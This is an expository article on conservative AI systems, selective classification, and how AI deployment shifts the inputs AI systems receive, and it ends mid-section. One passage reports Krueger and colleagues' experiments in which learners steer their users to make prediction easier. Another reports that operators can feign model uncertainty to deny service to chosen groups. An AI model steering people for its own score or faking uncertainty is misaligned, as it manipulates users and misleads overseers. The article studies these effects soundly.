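# Self-induced distribution shift and the declining usefulness of conservative AI systems

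## Conservative systems, abstention and coverage

A conservative AI system acts only on inputs close enough to known, approved cases and declines the others. Declining, or *abstention*, can mean stopping, passing the case to a person or falling back on a safe default. Designers want such systems because machine learning models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and abstaining avoids those failures. But the more a system abstains, the less work it does. A loan model that declines nine applications in ten may be very accurate on the rest, but the bank still needs nearly all of its loan officers. A system's *coverage* is the share of inputs on which it acts, and it is the simplest measure of how useful a conservative system is. Coverage depends on inputs staying close to the approved cases, which is uncertain because the spread of AI itself changes the inputs that AI systems receive.

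In machine learning, this design goes back at least to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may reject an input. It came up much later in AI alignment, the study of how to keep capable AI systems acting as their operators intend. The worry there was that a system that pursues a goal very effectively might satisfy it in odd ways its operators never had in mind.

### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

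Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the alignment version on Arbital, an online reference wiki. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* begins with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a set of numbers and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set but 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 30 it admits | 7 | 9 | 23 |
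|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 15 | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | in | in | out |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | in | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | out | out | out |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will pick the first, which also admits −1 and $9^{999}$, numbers that have little in common with 3 and 19 apart from being odd. The fourth rule admits nothing new. Yudkowsky's conservative concept is a rule between these extremes that is simple and also admits as few cases as possible. The second and third rules both qualify. The third is narrower but slightly more complex, and the seven answers don't determine how much added complexity to accept for a narrower rule.

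The game matters because a goal is also a concept. One very early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest concept that separates those faces from everything else may also include microscopic smiley shapes, and a powerful system could make vastly more of those than of happy people. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a more everyday example, in which a system is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked to make a screwdriver. If it uses the simplest concept, it may make an extremely tiny one, because tiny ones take fewer resources to make. If it uses the narrowest, it may avoid making bad screwdrivers only by making none, reporting that just the 10,000 it scanned count as screwdrivers and that it cannot copy one exactly. Taylor and colleagues leave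 open what counts as a reasonable concept between the two extremes, and even whether "conservative concept" describes a single natural kind.

Arbital's "burrito problem" illustrates the benefit of a narrow boundary. Training on five burritos and five other objects gives a system no basis for learning that burritos must be free of poison, unless one of the counterexamples was poisonous. If designers add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a counterexample, the system may still allow ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. No designer can list every poison, but a tight boundary around five wholesome burritos should exclude them all without naming any. The boundary must be drawn around the burritos themselves rather than images of them, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical on camera.

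The same preference can apply to methods. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, even if it could assemble one with nanomachines, because its plan should resemble the way people usually make burritos. In a video game, it moves a box by walking along the ground, as the human players did in its examples, even though it can fly. When an unusual method is better, Arbital proposes that the system flag the unusual step and show it to the user before acting. The system then asks instead of refusing, but someone has to spend time answering.

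A known weakness of the proposal is that a powerful optimizer could find any loophole in the definition of "conservative", so the constraint has to be free of loopholes. Arbital also lists as an advantage that a sufficiently conservative optimizer might keep using options like the approved ones even after large new regions of possible plans open up. This helps only while such options still exist, which depends on the world outside the system.

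### Asking which idea the user meant

A system that learns a conservative concept adopts one narrow rule. With *inductive ambiguity identification*, the system instead detects that several rules fit its data and asks the user which one they meant before adopting any. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable in which the US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well. Its builders then find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network has learned to detect brightness. A better classifier would detect that its data include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask which rule the user meant.

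A conservative system can keep every rule that fits the data so far and answer only where all of them agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyze this strategy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, works similarly and refers cases to a person when the rules disagree.

Suppose the four rules in the number game are the only candidates. All four exclude every even number and include 3, 5, 13 and 19. They differ on the other eleven odd numbers up to 30, so the system abstains on those. Asking the user about one of them can settle several others. If the user answers that 9 is out, only the last two rules still fit, and only 7, 11 and 17 remain undecided. If 9 is in, the first two rules fit and six numbers remain undecided.

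Such a system never errs on the cases it accepts, provided the true rule is among the candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with finitely many candidates, the share of inputs it declines shrinks, with high probability, at least as fast as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of labeled examples. With infinitely many candidates, a system that must never err may have to decline every input. They construct a distribution of inputs where this happens even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane. Requiring zero errors can therefore make a system useless even without distribution shift.

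### Measuring the trade

Most practical systems accept some errors in exchange for more coverage, and the theory of selective classification makes this tradeoff precise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair $(f,g)$, where $f$ is a predictor with an answer for every input $x$ and $g$ is a selection function. The system accepts the input and outputs $f(x)$ when $g(x)=1$, and declines to answer when $g(x)=0$.

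Let $P$ be the distribution that generates inputs $X$ together with their correct answers $Y$, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi=E_P[g(X)],\qquad R=\frac{E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs only. Mistakes that $f$ would have made on declined inputs do not count against it.

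Usually $g$ accepts an answer if its confidence score is at least a threshold $\theta$. A common score is the highest value the network assigns to any class. Suppose a model names the breed of dog in ten photographs, with scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.85, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55. Its answers at 0.82, 0.66 and 0.55 are wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
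|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers both coverage and risk, which is the intended tradeoff. Moving it from 0.7 to 0.8 discards a correct answer but keeps the wrong one scored 0.82, so coverage falls and risk rises slightly. Whether a higher threshold lowers risk depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that order-preserving calibration, the standard fix for badly scaled confidence, cannot correct a bad ranking.

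On real data, abstaining can lower a system's error while still letting it answer most inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was about 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. It answered 96% of the test images with a target error of 5%, and 79% with a target of 1%, where its measured error was 0.92%. These figures are from 2017 and are relevant here because coverage fell most over the last few percentage points of error reduction.

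*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle the trade-off between risk and coverage. A designer can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. If the inputs become harder, keeping to the maximum risk means giving up coverage, while keeping to the minimum coverage means accepting more errors. Conservative systems fit the first approach. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method keeps risk within a set maximum with a stated probability, 99.9% in their experiments, but the proof assumes that the examples used to set the threshold and the inputs met later come independently from the same distribution $P$.

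### Ambiguity, novelty and policy

Systems decline to answer for different reasons, and a changing world affects those reasons differently. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. *Ambiguity* arises where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, often because two classes overlap, as when a dog has the build of one breed and the coat of another. *Novelty* arises when an input is too different from anything in the training data. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, gives two examples of novelty. When a dog classifier is shown a cat, none of the available answers is right. There is a right answer when a classifier trained on summer photographs is shown a dog in snow, but the model's guess is unreliable.

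Novelty and ambiguity need different detectors. To find a novel input, a system needs only its reference set, the known cases it compares new ones against, and Schuster points out that it usually doesn't need their labels. It can run the check before the predictor starts. Ambiguity depends on the labels and often on the particular trained model. The remedies also differ. Adding photographs of dogs in snow will make snow familiar, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that more data will not separate two classes that truly overlap in the features available to the model.

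A third reason to abstain is *policy*. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if the question isn't unusual, because its developers anticipated such questions and decided it shouldn't answer them. Similarly, the system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) withholds some high-confidence predictions because they appear discriminatory, so that a human can review them.

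Policy refusals will increase if rules become stricter or users make more forbidden requests, but unfamiliar inputs alone are no reason to expect more of them. Novelty refusals increase as inputs move away from the reference set. Ambiguity refusals increase when new inputs fall between known classes, as they would for the dog classifier if crossbreeds became popular. A raw count of abstentions is therefore weak evidence that the world has become unfamiliar, and even a count sorted by cause can mislead. Rabanser shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence for chosen groups of users and deny them service by feigning uncertainty, while overall accuracy stays high.

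### Changed inputs and changed answers

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it is used on. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either or both factors can change. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so that the same input now has a different correct answer.

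These cases affect the formulas above differently because coverage, $E_P[g(X)]$, contains no $Y$. Suppose a kennel club splits one breed into two. The photographs look the same as before, so a fixed system accepts as many of them and its coverage is unchanged. But some of its answers are now wrong, which raises its selective risk. A check for unfamiliar inputs cannot detect this, however strict its threshold.

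A change in the inputs can change coverage even when the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose the dog classifier accepts 90% of summer photographs and 20% of those with snow. If one photograph in ten shows snow, coverage is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83$. If half of them do, it falls to $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55$. A shift toward familiar inputs raises coverage in the same way. This example assumes that the confidence score is lower for photographs with snow, but Taylor and colleagues describe neural networks as notoriously overconfident. If the score stays high for those photographs, coverage doesn't fall, but more of the accepted photographs may be misclassified.

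Inputs can shift for reasons unrelated to AI, such as changing seasons, changing fashions and broken sensors. Taylor and colleagues describe a case in which the use of a classifier causes the shift, because the Soviets learn that the Army is using it and start disguising their tanks.

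## Changes in inputs that AI deployment causes

*Self-induced shift is* a change in an AI system's inputs caused by the deployment of that system or other AI systems. *Outside shift* is the change that would have happened without AI. If the Soviets disguise their tanks because the Army uses a classifier, the resulting change in the photographs is self-induced, whereas repainting the tanks white for winter causes outside shift. Self-induced shift is measured against what the inputs would have been on the same date in a world without AI, because a comparison of inputs before and after deployment would also include outside shift.

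### A distribution for every model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its standard mathematical form. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Learning theory usually assumes one fixed distribution of inputs and answers. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, $D(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. $D(\theta)$ is the joint distribution of inputs and answers that results when people use the model with those parameters. In causal terms, it is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the parameters to $\theta$. Every candidate model has its own distribution, but a developer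 can observe only the deployed model's.

The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

The term on the left is the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a heap of earth, $W_1$ is the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. The term on the right is $\varepsilon$ times the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters, so $\varepsilon$ caps how far the data can move per unit of change in the model. Suppose a lender's model has one parameter, the weight it gives to savings, and each extra unit of weight leads every applicant to show $300 more in the bank on the day they apply. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 moves every applicant by $600, which is $300 per unit of weight, so $\varepsilon$ is 300.

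The map can change the inputs, the answers or both. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's bias depends on a feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1, and on the model's score. The chance of heads is $1/2+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a coin with $X=1$ lands heads 70% of the time under $\theta=0$ and 80% under $\theta=1$. The distribution of $X$ never changes, so a system that decides whether to act based on $X$ has the same coverage under both models.

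*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes loan applicants who make their finances look better than they are to gain approval from applicants whose finances really improve. The inputs change in both cases, but the chance that an applicant with given finances repays the loan changes only in the first case.

A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee steady coverage, because a selection function jumps from "accept" to "decline" at its threshold. If a third of all inputs lie just inside the threshold, a tiny shift can push them all out. Even $\varepsilon=0$ doesn't rule out self-induced shift. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the research that grew out of Perdomo and colleagues' paper, treats $\varepsilon=0$ as the static case, where every model produces the same distribution. But applicants might write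 differently for any automated reader, whatever its parameters. The map from models to distributions would then be constant, but the inputs would still differ from those in a world with no automated reader, so measuring self-induced shift also requires a comparison with that world.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that the basic map covers only changes caused by deploying the model, and that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of earlier deployments. Other researchers have extended the map to effects that build up over time and to several developers whose models affect the same population.

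### Causing a shift without an incentive to cause it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. A collision alert causes a desirable shift of this kind when it helps drivers avoid crashes. If a crash-prediction model trained in summer encounters snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because the weather caused it. The term is narrower than self-induced shift because it excludes the effects of other AI systems.

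Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a learning algorithm will come to exploit shifts that its own outputs cause. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. They call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would raise the score, and *revealed* if the learner would pick the behavior up given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A system can also cause a shift without any incentive to do so, as when a traffic service recommends an empty road and the drivers who follow the advice fill it.

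In the first of two very small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, but the learner is set up to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect.

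The baseline learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, these learners often failed both tests, even though the score they were trained on hadn't changed, because the selection step favored learners whose earlier behavior had made their later task easier. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed without this selection step in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

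Their third experiment simulated a news site. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but its audience and their interests also drifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user. The audience also changed without population-based training, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. Revealing the incentive enlarged a shift that was already happening, and only did so for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it made, largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but not on the news site.

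These toy environments indicate the direction of the effect but not its size in real recommenders. An audience of one type is easy to predict, and a conservative recommender would probably accept more inputs from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *steering*, as opposed to learning, for changing a population to make it easier to predict. A system rewarded for coverage would have an incentive to steer its users toward its reference set. Self-induced shift lowers coverage only when it moves inputs away from that set, and this incentive would usually move them toward it.

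### One system's effect and the effect of all the others

A company that uses AI to screen job applications changes those applications a little, because applicants learn what gets through. Other companies' screening systems and the chatbots that applicants write with change them too. Suppose 5% of applications were atypical when the company launched its system, meaning they were too far from the system's reference set by its own measure. Some years later, the share would be as follows in four possible worlds.

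| | No other AI | Other AI in use |
|---|---|---|
| Company's system not in use | 6% | 21% |
| Company's system in use | 8% | 25% |

Outside shift accounts for the rise from 5% to 6%, and AI accounts for the other 19 points. If the company withdrew its system, the share would fall from 25% to 21%, so the system's own effect is 4 points. Acting on fewer applications can reduce those 4 points but not the 15 that other AI would have added anyway. The system's effect also depends on the other AI. Without it, the system would add only 2 points, perhaps because applicants would adapt more slowly without a chatbot's help.

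An AI system can change the inputs even when it declines cases. Applicants who know the system exists may still tailor their applications to it, and another AI may handle the cases it declines. The combined effect of AI systems on inputs would fall if all operators cut back together, but no single operator can make that happen.

Market structure affects how much a firm's AI system changes its own inputs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a traffic service with millions of users can reshape traffic, and that its influence shrinks if a competitor takes some of those users. They measure a firm's influence by its *performative power*, the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, and neither of two firms offering perfect substitutes has any. A firm without this power may still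 receive inputs that AI services have collectively changed.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe how people and other algorithms adapt to deployed AI systems. Students may study differently when they have AI tutors, recruiters may adjust their criteria once software screens candidates, and pricing algorithms learn from each other's prices. They argue that the harder a system exploits a regularity, the faster others adapt and remove that regularity. This is a position paper, which supports the claim with reasons and examples but doesn't measure the rate of adaptation. If they're right, a conservative system should provoke little adaptation itself, but it would still be exposed to the adaptation that more aggressive systems provoke.

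### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some hospital models estimate a patient's risk so that doctors can intervene. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The records now contain a high-risk patient who stayed well, so the model appears to have exaggerated the risk.

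Deployment can also have the opposite effect, making a model's prediction more likely to come true. In Balcarcel and colleagues' hypothetical example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without it, and a model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients.

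Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of such effects in a 2023 simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, reported in I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A model that predicted death was retrained once after use and lost 9–39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome that a model correctly leaves unflagged, because of its own earlier use. Other AI can cause a similar shift. When a model for kidney injury had been in use first, a new model for predicting death lost 8–15%. When hospitals used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

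In a simulation, AI causes these losses because the simulation is designed that way. In a real hospital, their size would depend on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatments work. Vaid explained in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that preventing a bad outcome changes the relationship between patient data and outcomes, and that this changed relationship then becomes part of the medical records.

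Much of the change that AI deployment causes is in outcomes rather than inputs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version of the theory, *outcome performativity*, in which the features $X$ stay fixed and the outcome depends on both $X$ and the prediction. For example, a patient who arrives with sepsis looks the same whether or not the hospital uses a warning model. If a model uses only data from arrival, deployment changes the correct answers while its inputs stay the same, so coverage holds but selective risk can rise. The case counts as self-induced shift when a model uses data recorded after an AI warning, such as the blood pressure of a patient who has already received fluids.

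Hospital data also shift for reasons unrelated to AI. According to I.M. Matters, the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 in simulated use from 2018 to 2023. The model's performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, the main pandemic years. Because the use was simulated, the model's predictions can't have caused the decline.

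### Driverless cars that meet each other

In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot that Waymo had rented for its idle driverless taxis complained that the cars were honking at one another at all hours. One neighbor, Randol White, had at first welcomed the cars because they replaced the rowdy crowds who parked there for Giants games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Business Insider's *Waymo robotaxis have made their standby parking lot into a honking mess* (2024) describes episodes that lasted about an hour and began as early as 4 a.m. Waymo explained in ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) that its software honks to prevent slow-speed crashes, for example when someone backing out of a parking spot gets too close.

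Nearly all of this change in inputs was due to AI. Without driverless taxis, the lot would have held cars with human drivers, who could hear a horn and respond. The change was also very local. If driverless cars made up 2% of a city's traffic and mixed evenly with the rest, about 2% of the vehicles each one met would be driverless, but in a lot reserved for them, nearly all would be.

Whether the honking counts as a system's own effect depends on whether the "system" is one car or Waymo's whole fleet. A single car that stayed silent would still have sat among honking cars, so for that car the shift came from others. The fleet as a whole caused the shift itself, and Waymo could reduce it by parking fewer cars there or changing their software. But the OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024) records that the honking continued after Waymo first tried to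 stop it.

According to the reports, the cars honked at a nearby vehicle that was backing up, as their software was designed to do, although no driver was there to hear it. The reports don't describe any cars stopping because the scene was unfamiliar. The lot is therefore good evidence that AI systems can change the inputs that AI systems receive, but not that such changes make them abstain.

### Machine-written text on the web

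Web text is the best-measured case. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

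Software that detects machine-written text flags some human writing and misses some machine writing, so a raw count of flagged pages can mislead. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, tested them on texts of known origin, and estimated their false alarm rates from pages archived before 2022, when there was little AI text to find. Their 95% interval for August 2026 runs from 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the detectors' error rates but depends on the researchers' assumptions about how those rates vary.

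Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from summer 2025, about 9% of which showed signs of AI use. They also cite work by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of the whole web can still rise while the share among new articles stays level, as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

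The 24% share of pages with AI-written text doesn't measure how much AI has changed what models read, because some of those pages are human drafts that a chatbot polished, and people would have written some of the others themselves. The share also depends on which pages a model reads. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the group of sites with the most influential links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least connected group, which includes many small businesses and personal sites. If 90% of the pages a model read came from the best-connected group and 10% from the least connected, about 13% of them would contain AI text.

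The estimate pools text from every language model, so it measures their combined effect. If one company stopped its model from writing for the web, other models would keep adding text, and whatever its model had already written would stay online. Acting less therefore slows the growth of a system's own effect in this case but doesn't undo it. The basic distribution map has no memory, so it leaves out the lasting effect of earlier text.

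### Attribution without a comparison world

The company with the screening system in the earlier example can observe only that atypical applications made up 5% of the total at launch and make up 25% now. The other three cells of the table describe situations that never occurred, so the company cannot tell from these two figures how much of the 20-point rise, if any, AI caused.

People would make predictions even without AI. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines outcome performativity for any predictor, including a human expert. Doctors warned one another about patients long before hospitals had risk models, so the effect of a model is the difference between what happens after its warnings and what would have happened after theirs.

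An experiment can estimate how much a single system changed the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients and predicts that 30 of them will develop kidney injury under ordinary care, but only 20 do. The warnings may have prevented ten cases, the model may have overestimated the risk, or treatment may have improved everywhere. Suppose the hospital had randomly chosen which wards would see the warnings. If 27 of 100 comparable patients in the wards that did not see them developed kidney injury, the warnings prevented about seven cases, and something else explains the other three cases in the gap.

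Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomize whole units or hospitals, but note that these are expensive and can take years. By then, patients and practice may have changed enough to make the model outdated. A hospital can instead keep a permanent *hold-out set* of patients whose care proceeds without the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) uses EuroSCORE2, a cardiac risk score, to show why this is needed. A new model fitted to current records would estimate patients' risk after their doctors had seen the old score and possibly acted on it. A hold-out set avoids this problem, but its patients go without a warning that might have helped them.

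Good records can sometimes replace an experiment. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence doctors' decisions, since most proposed remedies depend on that information. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work that recovers a prediction's effect from records of inputs, predictions and outcomes. This method works in some settings, such as when the earlier model suitably randomized its predictions. It is not guaranteed to work when the predictions were a continuous, deterministic function of the inputs. Patients with identical data then always received the same prediction, so the records don't allow a direct comparison of different predictions for the same kind of patient.

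None of these methods isolates the combined effect of all AI. A hospital can withhold its own model from some wards, but it can't withhold the chatbots that patients consult or the software that other clinics use. Visokay and colleagues use pages from before 2022 to correct their detectors, but those pages can't show what people would have published in 2026 without language models.

The screening company could still measure its own system's effect by switching the system off in randomly chosen regions, provided that applicants there knew about it and adjusted. If the share of atypical applications in those regions settled at 21%, the company's system would account for 4 points of the rise, but the company couldn't tell how much of the other 16 points came from other AI.

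## The argument premise by premise, with a numerical model

AI deployment changes the inputs that AI systems receive, but that alone doesn't make a conservative system less useful. Coverage falls only if the system declines many of the changed inputs and its operators can't make them familiar again quickly enough. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Wide deployment of AI keeps changing the inputs that AI systems receive.
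2. Many of the changed inputs are atypical.
3. A conservative system abstains on atypical inputs.
4. Its operators can't renew the reference set as fast as the inputs change without weakening the *safeguard*, the assurance that the system acts only where someone has bounded its error or approved its behavior.

The conclusion is that coverage falls over time.

Researchers in several fields each hold one or two of these premises, but no published work appears to combine all four. The argument combines their claims, and someone who holds one premise may well reject the conclusion.

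### Who holds each premise

The first premise has the most support. Perdomo and colleagues consider performative effects ubiquitous. For instance, a crime forecast can change where police patrol, which may deter the crime. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots. What a user types next may depend on the model's last reply and the interface's design, so a record of past conversations doesn't determine what future ones will look like. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes a web where AI agents act, communicate and collaborate for their users. Much of what one agent reads there would come from other agents.

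The word "keeps" matters here. If AI changed the inputs once and then stopped, operators could be slow and still catch up eventually.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) come closest to advocating the second premise. They expect future systems to work in larger, more connected environments with more feedback loops, and they think this will lead to more extreme events than today's. Their example of an extreme event caused by computers is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and to each other, erasing a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. They also point out that people who misuse AI have a reason to try new methods, because familiar misuse is easier to catch.

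The second premise requires atypical inputs to be common, because coverage is a share of all inputs. Extreme events, though, are rare. If one input in ten thousand comes from a market crash, declining it barely reduces coverage, even if it matters more than all the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that changes in rare but consequential cases can matter while aggregate performance stays stable.

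*Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a steady source of distribution shift. New image generators keep introducing new patterns and artifacts, so the pictures that a detector of AI images has to classify keep drifting away from its training data. How much this matters depends on the system's task. The detector examines those artifacts, but a dog classifier might accept the same pictures without trouble.

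The third premise is close to true by definition, since a conservative system is one that declines unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this works in cases of misuse, where an anomaly detector picks up something unusual, triggers a fail-safe policy and flags the example for a person. Whether real detectors catch the inputs they should is an empirical question.

The fourth premise makes two claims, that renewal is slow and that the ways to speed it up weaken the safeguard. On the first, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that a developer who retrains on the changed data will soon have to retrain again, because the new model also changes the data. On the second, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a system's performance covers only the conditions tested. A company that has tested its driverless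 cars on certain roads in certain weather needs more evidence before extending the claim to other roads. By the same reasoning, an operator who adds new inputs to the reference set without checking the system's performance on them raises coverage but loses the assurance that the system performs well on inputs in the set.

Neither work claims that renewal must be slower than the shift. A system that needs repeated retraining could still be retrained often enough to keep up. The claim that renewal is slower is the weakest premise in the argument, because no one credited here defends it directly.

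### Whether AI makes inputs more alike

AI could also make inputs more uniform, and a conservative system might then accept more of them. On Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, for example, the audience usually narrowed to a single type of user. If AI usually has this effect, the second premise is false.

The best evidence comes from writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked how much texts varied in writing complexity, month by month from 2018, across 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news network Patch and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers. The variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

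The link to AI is less certain than the decline. In the computer science abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT and then fell faster. The share of AI text helped predict later changes in variance for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch, whose series ended a year after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit test used lags of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months, so it had few observations for the number of coefficients it estimated.

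Sourati and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by 21–50% across the datasets and models. The cause is clear here because each rewritten text can be compared with its original. However, the three models are now old, and the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept such rewrites unchanged.

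*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. The effect may reach people who don't use the models. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysis of more than 740,000 hours of content, which found that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have become more common in everyday conversation.

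Other evidence suggests that some of the convergence is older than ChatGPT or isn't real. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify a scientific author's native language from their English. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, fell by 10–12 points over three periods. Most of the fall came before large language models, around 2016, when neural machine translation spread, and the later drop wasn't statistically significant. This counts against language models as the main cause, but neural translation is also AI, so the convergence could still be self-induced shift.

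Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, criticize a popular way of measuring convergence. Researchers turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and average the similarity between pairs of embeddings. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to 10 words each, then to longer lengths, up to 150. Average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 as the length increased. That rise was eight times the supposed effect in an earlier study by Liu, which had found conservative users' comments becoming more alike after late 2022.

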